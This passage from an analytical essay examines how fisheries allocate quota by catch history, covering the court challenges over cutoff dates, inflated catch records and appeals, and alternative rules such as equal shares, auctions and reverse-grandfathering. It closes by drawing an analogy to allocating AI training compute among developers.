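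The government mainly replied that counting 1991 catches would have set off a race to build catch history. In a 1992 environmental study, the council said a later cutoff would have drawn in more fishers and pushed existing ones to "adopt extreme fishing methods" to increase their quota. The council also said this would have made it harder for people to work out what they would get under each option. It accepted that a later cutoff would have given more quota to current participants.

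The government's own delays weakened its position. The Secretary had 110 days to issue the rule after receiving the council's plan, but took 379. The plaintiffs said the delay had pushed the qualifying years further into the past, and Kleinfeld agreed that it made the question closer.

The court upheld the rule anyway. Congress hadn't defined "present participation", and had listed it as one factor among several. When the council began work on the plan in 1990, the years 1988 to 1990 were roughly the present, and any rule takes time to write. Kleinfeld also accepted the argument about speculation, writing that because the allocation would last for decades, extending the cutoff would have created an "enormous" incentive to put money and time into the fishery. But he said the three-year gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness", and he called the case "troubling and difficult".

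#### Pacific whiting: the agency loses

The gap was more than twice as long in the next big case. The Pacific council's control date for trawl quotas was 6 November 2003, and the agency issued the final rule in October 2010. For whiting, the rule counted fishing boats' catches from 1994 to 2003. Onshore processing plants also received whiting quota, and for them the rule counted deliveries from 1998 to 2004.

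Several harvesting and processing companies sued, saying that the agency had ignored current harvests. In December 2011 Judge Thelton Henderson ruled for them. He found that the agency hadn't adequately explained why the 2003 control date mattered for some purposes and not others. It had said it needed to respect that date, but it had used 2004 for processors and had looked at harvests as late as 2006 for overfished species (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Defendants' and Intervenor-Defendants' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2013).

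By then the quotas had been in use for almost a year and were difficult to undo. Henderson's *Order on Remedy*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in February 2012, left the existing allocation in place and gave the agency until 1 April 2013 to reconsider it. The agency had already started issuing that year's quota, which owners could sell or lease to each other. If it later cut someone's share, it might not be able to tell who now held the quota issued for that share, or whether somebody had already caught the fish.

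Cancelling individual quotas during the review would have left only a limit on the total catch, and Henderson noted that other boats might then have caught more fish, faster, before the plaintiffs could. The plaintiffs therefore had to fish for another season under the allocation they had challenged, even though they had won the ruling.

The dispute affected other owners too. The Pacific Fishery Management Council had temporarily banned the sale of lasting quota shares, and the ban was due to end for all species at the end of 2012. After the ruling, the council recommended continuing the ban as necessary. This inconvenienced owners who hoped to sell, but it kept buyers from paying for shares that the review might reduce.

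#### Pacific whiting: the same dates win

The council spent much of 2012 on the review. It studied qualifying periods that ran as late as 2007 and 2010, held three meetings and heard more than seven hours of testimony. It then recommended keeping the original years, and the agency agreed on 28 March 2013. Fifteen of the 19 public comments on the proposal supported keeping them.

The companies sued again the next day. This time Henderson ruled for the agency, and two of the companies appealed. In its opening brief, Pacific Dawn (2014) argued that the agency had given quota to holders of idle permits at the expense of people who currently depended on the fishery. The companies said that 34 of the permit holders who received quota, almost 20%, no longer fished for whiting.

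The agency replied that only 1.5% of the permits were truly inactive, and that most of the 34 had been active in the qualifying years, fished in other fisheries or sectors, or held their permits as an investment. That is a generous definition of activity, since someone who keeps an unused permit as an investment resembles the owners who worry regulators in a race for catch history, except that this owner's landings were made before the cutoff.

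The agency had better answers on other points. Most current participants had fished or processed whiting in the qualifying years, and later cutoffs would have changed the quota of most of them by fairly modest amounts. Including the older years spread quota among more people and ports. Processors had no clear warning until 2005 that the 2003 date might apply to them, and some had invested before that date in plants that only started earning history in 2003 and 2004. Processing plants also can't move between fisheries to collect history, as boats can.

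In August 2016 the appeals court upheld the allocation. Ikuta doubted that fishing in 2003 or 2004 could count as "present participation" in 2010, and the agency hadn't claimed that it did. But the law only required the agency to consider present participation, and it had done so before giving more weight to other goals. The court accepted the agency's reasons, which were to avoid rewarding increases after the control date and to keep future control dates credible.

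The Environmental Defense Fund (2013), which had joined the case on the agency's side, called Henderson's second ruling a win for the fishery and fishermen, but the companies that had expanded since 2003 disagreed.

### What the cases mean for a council

The same judge ruled against the cutoff years in 2011 and upheld them in 2013. The main difference was that by 2013 the agency had studied later years and explained why it rejected them. A council that wants to keep an old date should probably do that analysis before its first decision, and treat boats and processors alike unless it can explain the difference.

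In the 2016 decision, the judges accepted about seven years for whiting, even though the three-year gap in the halibut case had worried them. But Ikuta pointed out that the whiting companies hadn't argued that the process was unduly prolonged, so the decision doesn't necessarily protect agencies however long they take. A plaintiff who could show that the agency had wasted several of those years might do better.

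The whiting case also showed that a control date can become harder to abandon once people have relied on it, even though the notice officially promises nothing. One of the council's objectives was to disrupt current fishing as little as possible, and the companies said that ignoring recent years did the opposite. The agency answered that people had made business decisions assuming recent years probably wouldn't count, so changing the date would disrupt them, and the court accepted this.

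A council with an old control date can keep it and exclude more of the current fleet, or choose a newer one and reward some of the people who ignored the first. The Mid-Atlantic council left both options open in the squid fishery. In 2013 it had control dates from 2003, 2010 and 2013, and it reserved the right to use any of them or none. An owner who had revived an idle boat in 2011 was too late for the first two dates but in time for the third, so he or she might still have benefited from ignoring the council's warnings.

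## Checking catch records and settling appeals

Once the qualifying period has closed, owners can't gain quota by landing more fish, but they can still gain it by claiming fish they never caught. A false claim uses no fuel and removes no fish from the stock, but it takes quota from other claimants and may mislead scientists who use reported catches to estimate the stock.

### How owners inflate a record

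The simplest way to falsify a catch record is to report landings that never happened, which people in the British industry called "paper fish" or "ghost fishing". An owner can also misreport real fish, by recording the catch of a boat that won't qualify under the name of one that will, or by recording cod from one area as cod from another. This is harder to detect because the fish exist and somebody bought them.

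Many programmes allow people to buy catch history, but this creates a risk that two people will claim the same landings. For example, the seller and the buyer of a boat may both claim its past catch. A clear rule on who owns the history settles which claim is right, but officials still have to detect the duplicate claims.

Leasing causes similar confusion. Under Britain's former system, catch history went to the boat that landed the fish. Hatcher, Pascoe and colleagues (2002) calculate in *Future options for UK fish quota management* that if an owner leased out 100 tonnes for one year, the lessee had to hand back 33 tonnes in each of the next three years to restore the original records.

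### Why owners later hide fish instead

Reporting more catch increases an owner's claim before the allocation but uses up their quota once limits are in force. In 2024, leasing the right to land one pound of red snapper cost about $4.15, nearly two-thirds of what the fish sold for, so an owner could save that much by landing a pound without reporting it. Regulators who have spent years looking for fabricated catches therefore have to start looking for unreported ones.

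Hatcher and colleagues argue that a quota is enforceable only if the expected fine is at least as large as the profit from breaking it. The same reasoning applies to false catch records. In the earlier example, each tonne of catch history earned $10,000 of quota, so 20 false tonnes would bring in $200,000. If officials had a one-in-ten chance of catching the owner, and cancelled the false quota when they did, they would also need to impose a fine of $1.8 million to make the lie unprofitable. If the chance were one in two, a fine of $200,000 would be enough.

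Where the regulator keeps recalculating shares from recent catches, owners have reason both to hide catch that exceeds their quota and to exaggerate catch that counts towards future shares. An owner who has run out of North Sea quota but has some left in the Irish Sea can do both by reporting North Sea cod as Irish Sea cod.

### Which records to trust

Skippers in the UK have to keep logbooks and provide landing declarations and sales notes, according to the government's *Fishing activity and landings data collection and processing*. A regulator may also be able to get records from processors, tax authorities and tracking equipment.

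| Record | Who produces it | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook | Skipper | Place, date and estimated catch | The claimant's side wrote it |
| Landing declaration | Skipper or owner | Weight brought ashore | The claimant's side wrote it |
| Sales note or receipt | Usually the buyer | Weight and price | Misses fish sold informally |
| Processing and export records | Processor or exporter | That the fish existed | May not identify the boat |
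| Tax return | Owner | Total income from fishing | Doesn't give tonnes or areas |
| Vessel tracking | Equipment on board | Where the boat was | Doesn't weigh the catch |

Logbooks and landing declarations are the least independent of these, and if the two agree, that may only be because the same person filled in both. Tax returns also come from the owner, but they are still useful because the owner had a reason to keep reported income low. An owner who now claims a much larger catch than the returns suggest has to explain why they reported so little income.

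Buyers' records are better evidence if the buyer has nothing to gain. But some processors own boats, and in the Pacific whiting programme processors received quota for the deliveries they had taken, so a buyer and a skipper could both have profited from the same false receipt. Records that both sides made before anyone mentioned quotas are more reliable.

Catch records are easiest to check when a fleet sells to only a few buyers. When Australia allocated quota for southern bluefin tuna in 1984, most of the catch went to four or five canneries or to Japan, so officials could compare logbooks with cannery sales documents and export papers. A quarter of that quota depended on the value of each owner's boat, and the government hired an outside marine surveyor to value all the boats, according to Meany's chapter in Shotton.

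### Checking a claim of 120 tonnes

Suppose an owner claims 120 tonnes of cod from an eastern fishing area in the qualifying year. The logbook and the landing declarations each total 120 tonnes, but buyers' sales notes total only 80.

Part of the gap has legitimate causes. The buyers weighed gutted fish, but the claim is for whole fish. If gutting removes a sixth of the weight, 80 tonnes of gutted cod was 96 tonnes when whole. The owner says another 14 tonnes went straight to a smokehouse, and the smokehouse's intake records confirm it.

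The official rejects the remaining 10 tonnes, all from one trip. No buyer has a record of the fish, and the tracking data show the boat in harbour that week. The tax return reports $330,000 of sales, which comes to 110 tonnes at an average of $3,000 a tonne.

Tracking also puts one of the properly sold catches, of 6 tonnes, in the western area.

| Result | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Accepted for the eastern area | 104 |
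| Moved to the western area | 6 |
| Rejected | 10 |
| Total claimed | 120 |

None of this proves fraud, because the skipper may have copied a trip into the logbook twice or written down the wrong area. But the official doesn't need to prove fraud to refuse the 10 tonnes if the rules require the owner to show that the catch was real.

### Paper fish in Britain

Britain's rules seem to have worked the other way round, at least in a dispute over Irish Sea cod in 1990. Boats outside the producers' organisations (fishers' associations that managed quota for their members) shared a quota of 1,858 tonnes. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, Scottish boats had apparently taken about half of it in June and early July. Boats normally fish for cod in the Irish Sea in winter and spring. Other fishers suspected that the cod came from the North Sea or the west of Scotland.

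The fisheries minister, John Gummer, accepted that the circumstantial evidence pointed to misreporting, but said that officials could penalise boats only after a successful prosecution. By then the quota had run out and the government had closed the fishery to the whole group, including boats that had reported honestly. The Scottish boats reported landing roughly 930 tonnes, so at most that much was false, and nobody had yet proved that any of it was. The skippers may have mainly wanted to get around limits elsewhere, with the extra catch history as a bonus.

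Producers' organisations could exploit the rules more directly. Until 1995 they could choose each year which quotas to manage. An organisation could leave a stock under the government's monthly limits while its members built up a strong record, then ask for an allocation based on that record. Hatcher and colleagues say some members also allegedly reported fish as coming from areas where their organisation had no allocation, so that the fish wouldn't count against its quotas. In 1995 the government made the organisations accept allocations for all bottom-living species, partly to reduce ghost fishing.

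It then stopped recalculating the shares. It based the 1998 and 1999 allocations on the same 1994–96 landings as the 1997 allocations, so nobody could gain by inflating their catch while the change was under discussion. It formally fixed the shares from 1999. FAO's *Rights based management in the United Kingdom*, which describes the system from Shetland, also lists discouraging paper fish among the system's perceived advantages. However, any false landings already in the 1994–96 records counted permanently towards quota shares.

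Some misreporting of catches probably took place, given how many people in the industry and government believed it did, but its scale is unknown. Hatcher and Read, in their chapter in Shotton, say that fishermen increasingly abused the system, but they give no tonnage. The later study by Hatcher and colleagues found that the data for a rigorous evaluation of British quota management didn't exist.

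### A converted oil tanker in the South Pacific

Countries can inflate their records too, and the best-documented dispute concerns jack mackerel in the South Pacific. The stock was close to collapse while governments were setting up the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) to manage it. In 2013 its members agreed to limit the catch to 360,000 tonnes and divide it in proportion to what each had reported catching in 2010. Russia received no share, although it had reported 41,315 tonnes, all from a single ship, the *Lafayette*.

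In November 2009, Russia told the organisation's interim secretariat that the *Lafayette* would be fishing that season. The date mattered because later limits on fleet size counted ships that had been fishing in 2007, 2008 or 2009. French officials inspected the ship in Tahiti in January 2010. According to the summary that SPRFMO circulated, it had a winch but no trawl net or cables to pull one. The crew said it was meant to tow a net together with a second ship, which was still being converted. The French concluded that the *Lafayette* was a former oil tanker turned into a processing vessel. Spanish inspectors agreed after examining the ship in December 2011, according to the European Union's *Results of inspection of vessel Lafayette in the port of Las Palmas*.

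Peru supplied records showing that four of its boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to the *Lafayette* in 2010, about three-quarters of what Russia had reported. Peru had also reported its own catch of 40,516 tonnes, and its initial share of the 2013 limit matches that full figure. If Russia's claim had also succeeded, both countries would have received quota for the same fish.

Russia objected to its zero share, and a panel of three heard the case in The Hague. *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (SPRFMO Review Panel, 2013) records the Russian representative's explanation that under Russian law, a vessel with a large quota could hire others to help fill it and count their catch as its own. The British rule for leased quota is the opposite. But Russia agreed with Chile that the 2013 limits applied only to fish taken directly from the sea, and the panel accepted that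 reading. The panel said it couldn't tell where the remaining 10,040 tonnes had come from.

The secretariat couldn't either. It had asked both countries for detailed records of their 2010 fishing, and Peru eventually supplied them. Russia argued that the detailed standards weren't binding and that its high-seas vessels had been under laxer reporting rules at the time. Allen and Mansfield (2013), the organisation's acting executive secretary and its chair, acknowledge in *Information Paper for the Review Panel* some early uncertainty about how much detail countries had to send. It would have been better to settle this before 2010, the year whose catches ended up determining the shares.

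Even so, the panel found that giving Russia nothing was unjustifiable discrimination. Russia had fished for jack mackerel long before the *Lafayette* arrived, and its zero allocation was an unplanned result of basing allocations on one year's catch and then rejecting the only catch Russia had reported for that year. Russia wanted 19,944 tonnes. If the organisation had accepted only the 10,040 tonnes of unknown origin, the same formula would have given Russia about 5,100 tonnes. The panel instead recommended letting Russian boats fish in 2013 only if the total catch looked likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and only until it reached that limit. This protected the stock and the other countries' allocations but gave Russia no guaranteed catch.

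The *Lafayette* case remains disputed, and the panel didn't find that anyone had falsified records. The evidence that the ship couldn't fish is strong, and it got stronger when Tallaksen (2014) reported, in *Pacific Andes now says Lafayette can't fish*, that a company spokesperson who had repeatedly argued that the ship could fish now said it wasn't a fishing vessel. But Russian officials may have sincerely believed that fish caught by hired boats belonged in their figures. The legal scholar Serdy (2016), in *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, identifies the incentive to over-report before an allocation as one of the issues the case raised.

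Russia did eventually get a share. SPRFMO's *Implementation Report* lists Russia's 2025 entitlement as 50,301 tonnes out of 1,419,119, or about 3.5%, compared with the 5.5% it had claimed in 2013. Russia transferred all but one tonne to other members.

### New Zealand's generous histories

Catch histories can add up to more than the fleet actually caught, even when everyone reports honestly. New Zealand's inshore programme let each fisher average the best two of three years, and boats don't all have their bad year at the same time. Suppose three boats each land 100 tonnes in two of the years and 60 tonnes in the third, with a different bad year for each boat. The fleet lands 260 tonnes every year, but the boats' official histories add up to 300 tonnes.

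In New Zealand, fishers who thought their catch figures were wrong, or didn't represent their usual fishing, could appeal to one of six regional committees. Connor reports in his chapter in Shotton that for many species the final catch histories added up to appreciably more than the fleet had caught in any of the years just before the quotas. He attributes this to the averaging, declining catches and the extenuating circumstances accepted in the reviews, and doesn't mention fraud.

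Meanwhile, the government wanted catches of several species to fall. In the Auckland area, the proposed cuts averaged 28% and went as high as 64%. In April 1986, each fisher received two figures for each stock. The higher figure was based on their full catch history, and the lower was what they would get if officials cut everyone's quota by the same percentage to fit the new limit. The government then offered to buy the difference.

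Fishers asked for too much at first. At the prices they bid, NZ$100 million would have paid for only 60% of the cuts the government wanted. The government then set lower prices, which achieved about a quarter of the cuts. Its final offer was about 20% below those prices, with compulsory cuts for anyone who refused. It bought 15,800 of the 21,500 tonnes it wanted for NZ$42.5 million, or about NZ$2,700 a tonne.

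Since the catch histories exceeded the real catch, part of the buy-back money probably paid for fish that nobody had been landing. The buy-back also meant that a successful objection could bring in cash within months. Regulators who plan a buy-back should therefore be especially careful about which histories they accept beforehand.

### Who has to prove what

A boat owner can appeal by challenging the record, asking for an exception, or disputing the formula. An owner who challenges the record claims that officials missed some landings. It makes sense for the owner to supply the proof, since he or she is more likely to have the receipts. This is hard on people who kept poor records, particularly owners of small boats. European rules, for example, required logbooks only on boats at least 10 metres long.

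Hardship claims are different because both sides may agree on the catch. The owner argues that it would have been higher without an illness, a breakdown or a wait for a new boat. Officials then have to estimate what the owner would have caught. Alaska avoided this problem by refusing all such appeals. The Australian tuna programme made a limited exception for people who had bought or were replacing a boat, if they met conditions such as having signed contracts and paid money before a fixed date. They received quota only for their investment, not for catches they might have made.

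Few owners succeeded in that programme's appeals, where the rules were narrow. A panel of four officials, none of whom had managed the fishery, visited the ports and heard 53 appeals in December 1984. It could decide only whether officials had applied the formula properly. It recommended quota for two people who had received none and more quota for six others, mostly because they produced evidence of catches that officials hadn't seen.

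Dissatisfied owners could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews Australian government decisions. It heard 24 cases and granted quota, or more quota, in five. Many owners had told the panel that they couldn't make a living on what they had received. The government had cut the total catch limit from 21,500 tonnes to about 14,500 at the same time, which no correction to the records could have changed. Meany thinks this cut had more to do with the owners' complaints than the formula did.

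The most serious challenge to New Zealand's quota system came from the Māori, who disputed the government's right to give the fish away, not anyone's landings. The government had designed the system without effectively consulting them. In late 1987 they won two High Court injunctions that stopped the government from adding more species. By then it had already allocated most of the quota, and the two sides didn't settle commercial fishing rights until 1992.

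### Who pays for a successful appeal

Suppose the catch limit is 10,000 tonnes, the accepted histories add up to 10,000, and appeals then add another 500. If quotas are percentages, everyone else's share shrinks, and a boat that expected 100 tonnes gets about 95. If quotas are fixed in tonnes, that boat keeps its 100, but owners now hold rights to 10,500 tonnes. The government then has to buy back 500 tonnes, cut everyone's quota, or let the fleet exceed the limit.

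New Zealand started with fixed tonnages, and its Quota Appeal Authority began hearing cases in 1987, after fishing under quotas had begun. Any tonnes it added would have had this effect. The government switched to percentages in 1990, mainly because it faced large cuts to the orange roughy quota and, under fixed tonnages, would have had to buy that quota back.

When quotas are percentages of the catch limit, successful appeals don't raise the total catch, but they shrink the quotas of honest owners, sometimes after those owners have bought a boat or borrowed against their quota. A regulator can avoid most of this by holding back a few per cent of the quota until the appeals are over, then sharing out whatever is left. Australia's first tuna allocations came to 14,184 tonnes, about 2% below the limit, although some of that gap may have been for small part-time fishers, who could each catch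 up to 5 tonnes without quota.

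## Allocation rules that do not reward extra catch

A regulator can also remove the reward for extra landings by allocating quota on some basis other than catch history. But any rule that owners can predict gives them a reason to do whatever earns quota under that rule. The table uses the earlier example, in which the quota is worth $100 million and a hundred identical boats land 10,000 tonnes in the only qualifying year. It adds the assumption that each boat is 40 feet long, and it does not account for uncertainty or delay.

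| Rule | What an extra tonne earns a small boat | What else owners can gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Catch history | About $10,000 | Buying another boat's history |
| 70% history, 30% boat length | About $7,000 | Longer boats |
| Boat length | Nothing | Longer boats |
| Equal shares | Nothing, once the boat qualifies | More licences |
| Auction | Nothing | More cash to bid with |
| Reverse-grandfathering | Less quota | Hidden catch, extra boats |

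### Equal shares

Divers in British Columbia harvest geoducks, which are large burrowing clams. When individual quotas began there in 1989, each of the 55 licences got the same amount, 160,000 pounds a year, so owners who had landed more clams in 1988 got no extra quota.

The fishers proposed this themselves. According to Muse's *Management of the British Columbia Geoduck Fishery* (1998), their association reported that at least 80% of members wanted individual quotas. Some of the top fishers were reluctant because equal shares would reduce their catch, but their opposition apparently disappeared within a year.

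Equal shares also avoid most arguments over records, because nobody can gain quota by inventing landings. *Quota options and recommendations for the 1995 geoduck clam fishery* (Harbo, Thomas and Hobbs) sets the 1995 quotas by dividing a recommended 4,621,650 pounds by 55, which gives 84,030 pounds each.

The licence was the valuable asset, and owners had originally qualified for one by landing clams. In the early 1980s the government generally required landings of more than 30,000 pounds in a qualifying year, worth about C$7,500 at the 1978 price. By 1990 the government roughly estimated that a licence was worth C$200,000. Few people could have foreseen this in 1979, but anyone who did would have made sure to land enough clams to qualify.

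There is some evidence that firms respond to thresholds like this. Costello and Grainger cite a study of the European carbon market, where factories had to reach a minimum output to qualify for free permits. The study found that firms raised their output in order to qualify.

If each licence carries a fixed tonnage instead of a share, every new licence adds to the total catch. British Columbia dealt with this in its fishery for herring eggs laid on kelp, where each licence allows about 7.3 tonnes of product. New licensees had to give up licences in the ordinary herring fishery, so the extra licences wouldn't put more pressure on the stock.

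Equal shares are harder to defend where boats differ a lot. In 1998, the province's herring fleet began dividing its catch equally among the licences in each area. Sporer's *Initial Allocation of Transferable Fishing Quotas in Canada's Pacific Marine Fisheries* reports that a group of owners complained that equal division ignored their past participation and their investment in boats and gear. Even so, 88% of the survey responses from that part of the fleet supported continuing the experiment.

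### Boat size, and mixtures with catch history

Allocating quota by boat size recognises investment without rewarding catch. In the example, the fleet's boats total 4,000 feet in length, so each extra foot would earn $25,000 of quota. Owners would lengthen their boats if they had time, or change whatever other measurement the formula used. The National Post's *This Fishery is Happy As a Clam* (2003) similarly notes that limits on boat length lead owners to build wider boats.

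It's hard to find a fishery that allocated quota by boat size alone, but British Columbia's halibut, sablefish and groundfish trawl programmes used it in part. They based 30% of the quota that went to boats on length and 70% on past catch. Surveyors had already measured the boats for licensing, so owners had little chance to gain by enlarging them.

The halibut formula came out of a four-day meeting in January 1990. At one point the industry's advisory board was considering 17 proposals, including equal shares, auctions and shares based on crew size. Only one of the 18 licence-holders on the board opposed the compromise.

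Basing quotas on boat length as well as catch history reduces the reward for extra catch, but the rest of the formula can undo that benefit. The halibut programme counted only each boat's best year from 1986 to 1989. In the running example, if each boat landed about the same amount every year, an extra tonne in the best year would earn about $7,000. If the regulator instead counted the total catch from all four years and ignored boat length, the extra tonne would earn about $2,500.

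This probably did limited harm, because most of the qualifying years had passed before quotas were under serious discussion. The sablefish programme moved even faster, which left owners little time to respond. Licence-holders asked for quotas in October 1989, and the department introduced them about nine months later, using each boat's better year out of 1988 and 1989.

### Auctions

In an auction, the government sells quota to the highest bidders, so past catch earns no quota and there is no free quota to attract newcomers. Owners who expect an auction also have no reason to fish less, and in Costello and Grainger's model they fish exactly as they would if no quotas were coming.

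Auctions are rare in fisheries. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, knew of four places that had used them as a main way to allocate individual quotas: Russia, Estonia, southern Chile and Washington State's Puget Sound, where the state sold rights to geoducks. Russia and Estonia found the results unsatisfactory and stopped. (The paper also says that no fishery had used equal shares, which the British Columbia programmes contradict.)

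The usual explanation is that auctions are politically unworkable because existing owners would have to pay for something they now do for free. That seems mostly right for a fishery full of established boats, but too strong as a general rule, given Chile and Puget Sound. Governments also commonly auction timber, oil leases and radio frequencies, particularly where nobody is using the resource yet.

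A regulator could auction only part of the quota. If it sold half and allocated the rest by catch history, an extra tonne of catch would earn $5,000 instead of $10,000.

### Reverse-grandfathering

Equal shares and auctions remove the reward for extra catch but leave the ordinary overfishing of an open fishery. Costello and Grainger's alternative, reverse-grandfathering, is meant to reduce that overfishing too. It keeps their earlier formula for free quota, A = F + θe, but makes θ negative, so each tonne caught before quotas begin reduces the flat grant F. Suppose F = $809,000 and θ = −$300. A boat that catches 1,000 tonnes gets quota worth $509,000, and each further tonne costs the owner $300 of quota, or $270 today after the 10% discount for delay. If fish sells for $1,500 a tonne, the owner will fish as if the price were $1,230. In the model, this means catching 18% less from the same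 stock.

Ideally, each owner would behave as if quotas already existed. If τ is the price of the right to catch one tonne once the market opens, and δ and ω are again the discount factor and the probability of a market, the ideal penalty is

θ = −τ/(δω).

In the high-seas simulation, τ is $594, δ is 0.9 and the market is certain, so θ is −$660. If owners thought a market was only 50% likely, the penalty would have to double to $1,320 a tonne to have the same effect.

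#### Why the best boats refuse

Owners can avoid the rule by turning down the free quota, fishing as much as they like now, and buying all their quota when the market opens. Without a flat grant, the owners of all 4,898 boats in the simulation would do this, and the rule would achieve nothing.

A large enough grant persuades most of them, but not the most productive. The paper's equations give the following results for three boats under F = $809,000 and θ = −$300:

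| Catch if the owner refuses | Catch if the owner accepts | Present value of free quota | Profit given up now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 820 tonnes | $507,000 | $24,000 | Accept |
| 3,100 tonnes | 2,542 tonnes | $42,000 | $75,000 | Refuse |
| 4,000 tonnes | 3,280 tonnes | −$158,000 | $97,000 | Refuse |

The owner of the second boat turns down free quota because earning it would mean giving up more profit than the quota is worth. Only boats with catches above about 3,000 tonnes fish as if no quotas were coming.

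A regulator therefore has to choose between a stronger penalty and wider participation. Costello and Grainger searched for the best rule that would neither cost the government money nor raise any, so the free quota had to be worth the same in total as the fishing rights. They arrived at the two figures above. A larger penalty drove away too many productive boats, while a smaller one restrained the remaining boats too little.

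| What fishers expect | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) | Yearly profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quotas | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Grandfathering | 18 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reverse-grandfathering | 38 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| (Quotas start at once) | 51 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Before any quota exists, reverse-grandfathering raises the stock by 19%, the catch by 4% and profit by 16% compared with no regulation. These percentages depend on the same assumed cost curve as the earlier grandfathering results, so they should be read with the same caution.

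#### Would it work in practice?

In the simulation, 81% of fishers do better under reverse-grandfathering followed by quota trading than under no regulation. The 19% who do worse are the most productive, because they have to buy quota they never needed before. They presumably catch much more than 19% of the fish, and Costello and Grainger acknowledge that this group might have the influence to block the plan. Comparing the plan with no regulation also makes it look easier to accept than it would be in a real negotiation, where the most productive fishers would hold out for ordinary grandfathering, which would suit them much better.

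Under the flat grant, a newcomer who registered a boat and caught almost nothing would receive quota worth nearly $809,000. In a real fishery, people would register boats, or split one business between several, until each grant was too small to be worth the trouble. A regulator would therefore still need a cutoff date for entry.

Owners would also have to believe that the government will really penalise large catches. If an owner sees more than a three in eight chance that the regulator will give in and pay $500 a tonne for catch history, instead of charging $300, extra catch again has a positive expected reward. Governments have used catch history so often that many owners would probably put the chance higher than that.

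Costello and Grainger support the rule only with theory and simulation, and they name no regulator that has tried it. They suggest that a formula with more than one penalty rate might keep the productive boats in the fishery while attracting fewer newcomers.

### What grandfathering has going for it

Anderson and colleagues argue that economists who favour auctions treat the profits from a fishery as a fixed gift of nature. They think people create much of that profit by finding fish, improving gear, developing markets and looking after the stock, and that fewer people will do these things if the government takes the profit.

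Their model concentrates on the cost of borrowing. Say a company's fishing rights are worth V and its other assets are worth w. If it gets the rights free, its wealth is V + w. If it buys them in a competitive auction, it pays close to V and is left with about w. Lenders charge poorer companies more, because they're likelier to default and have less to offer as security. The company keeps investing until

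cost of the last unit of investment = extra productivity × yearly profit ÷ interest rate

and a higher cost of finance means that it stops sooner. The effect should be largest for small firms that do nothing but fish, so auctions would also tend to favour big, diversified companies.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Anderson and colleagues say they lack comparable fisheries with different allocation rules. They instead cite examples such as New Zealand's abalone fishery, where the price of quota rose from about NZ$33,000 a tonne in 1988 to NZ$320,000 in 1993 as divers invested in better boats, research and farming. Secure rights could explain both the price rise and the investment, whether or not the divers had paid for those rights. The paper's evidence on finance comes from outside fishing. An American tax on undistributed profits in 1936–37 left firms with less of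 their own money and reduced their investment.

The larger weakness is that the argument supports free quota but not quota based on past catch. Equal shares would leave just as much money with the fleet. In fact, the geoduck fishery is a good example of the investment Anderson and colleagues have in mind. In 1997 its licence-holders paid their association C$31,000 per licence, which covered monitoring, stock surveys and research into increasing the number of clams.

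Rewarding the people who developed a fishery is a better reason to use catch history, but a formula based on recent catches may not do that. The widow rockfish fleet grew from nine boats to 70 in two years. If each boat had landed the fleet's average, a formula based on the latest year would have given the original nine only 13% of the quota between them.

In the earlier example of a hundred boats, the race cost owners $4.6 million in total, for quota with an expected present value of $40 million. Grandfathering would be better than an auction there only if it added about 12% to the value of the quota, even ignoring the damage to the stock. A gain that large isn't impossible, but on the simulated high seas the race costs half the fleet's yearly profit.

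A qualifying period that ended before anyone expected quotas would keep the advantages of grandfathering without encouraging a race to build catch history. Costello and Grainger doubt that regulators can still find one, because they think most users of unregulated resources now know that a market might come, and in many places nobody recorded past use. Regulators also ignore the advice to use an early period. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and then, by the pair's account, based free permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Costello and Grainger's worry that users already anticipate a market seems too pessimistic for most fisheries, since a vague expectation of quotas someday is a weak reason to lose money on fishing today.

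### Freezes and catch limits while talks go on

The regulator needs a way to restrain the fleet until quotas start, whatever allocation rule it prefers. The most common interim measure is to stop issuing licences. This keeps out new boats, but owners of unused licences can still start fishing, as some did in the surf clam fishery. The freeze also protects them from new competitors.

British Columbia's sablefish fishery closed to newcomers in 1981 with 48 licences. In one year of that decade only 22 boats fished, but by 1989 nearly all the licences were active. Some owners may have wanted catch history, although a growing market in Japan was reason enough to fish. The active fleet could more than double despite the freeze because so many licences had been unused.

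Active boats can also fish harder. Canada froze its halibut fleet at 435 licences in 1979. The fleet took 65 days to catch 5.7 million pounds in 1980, but only six days to catch 8.5 million pounds in 1990.

A freeze works better if the regulator also removes idle licences. The government did this in the geoduck fishery with the landings test. It issued 54 licences in 1978 and 101 in early 1979, before it stopped issuing them that June. By 1981 the test had cut the number to 52. But 44 boats landed a record 7.7 million pounds in 1984, because divers worked much longer hours.

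Buying out idle licences is gentler on their owners, but it can backfire if people expect it. Costello and Grainger cite research on owners who might build up their fishing fleets in the hope of selling boats to the government.

The other stopgap is an interim catch limit, which protects the stock if managers can enforce it. Enforcement is difficult when a fast fleet can land much of the year's catch in a day or two. Geoduck landings exceeded their limits by about 34% in total from 1984 to 1988, and the sablefish fleet exceeded its limit every year from 1981 to 1989. British Columbia's trawl managers tried trip and monthly limits instead, but as they tightened the trip limits, crews threw more fish overboard and misreported more of their catch.

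When catch limits succeed, the recovering stock can give owners of idle boats a reason to return, as the Cato Institute notes for trawlers. A catch limit therefore also needs a rule that new landings won't count toward quotas. A regulator can easily weaken such a rule. In 1983, the geoduck fishery's regulator also accepted first-time participants who had landed enough clams between June 1979 and the end of 1980, after the freeze had begun.

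## How a race for training history would run among AI developers

No government has yet divided training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model) among the companies that want it. If a government planned to allocate it by past use, developers who expected this would have the same reason as boat owners to inflate their records. The only evidence on whether they would do so comes from fisheries and similar cases, so any prediction of a race relies on analogy. AI training also differs from those cases in several ways, some of which would make the race worse.

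### What people have proposed

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes the plan that most resembles a fishing quota. Each year a regulator would give large AI companies free, tradable allowances for running finished models for customers. The plan doesn't limit training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI development would harm research.

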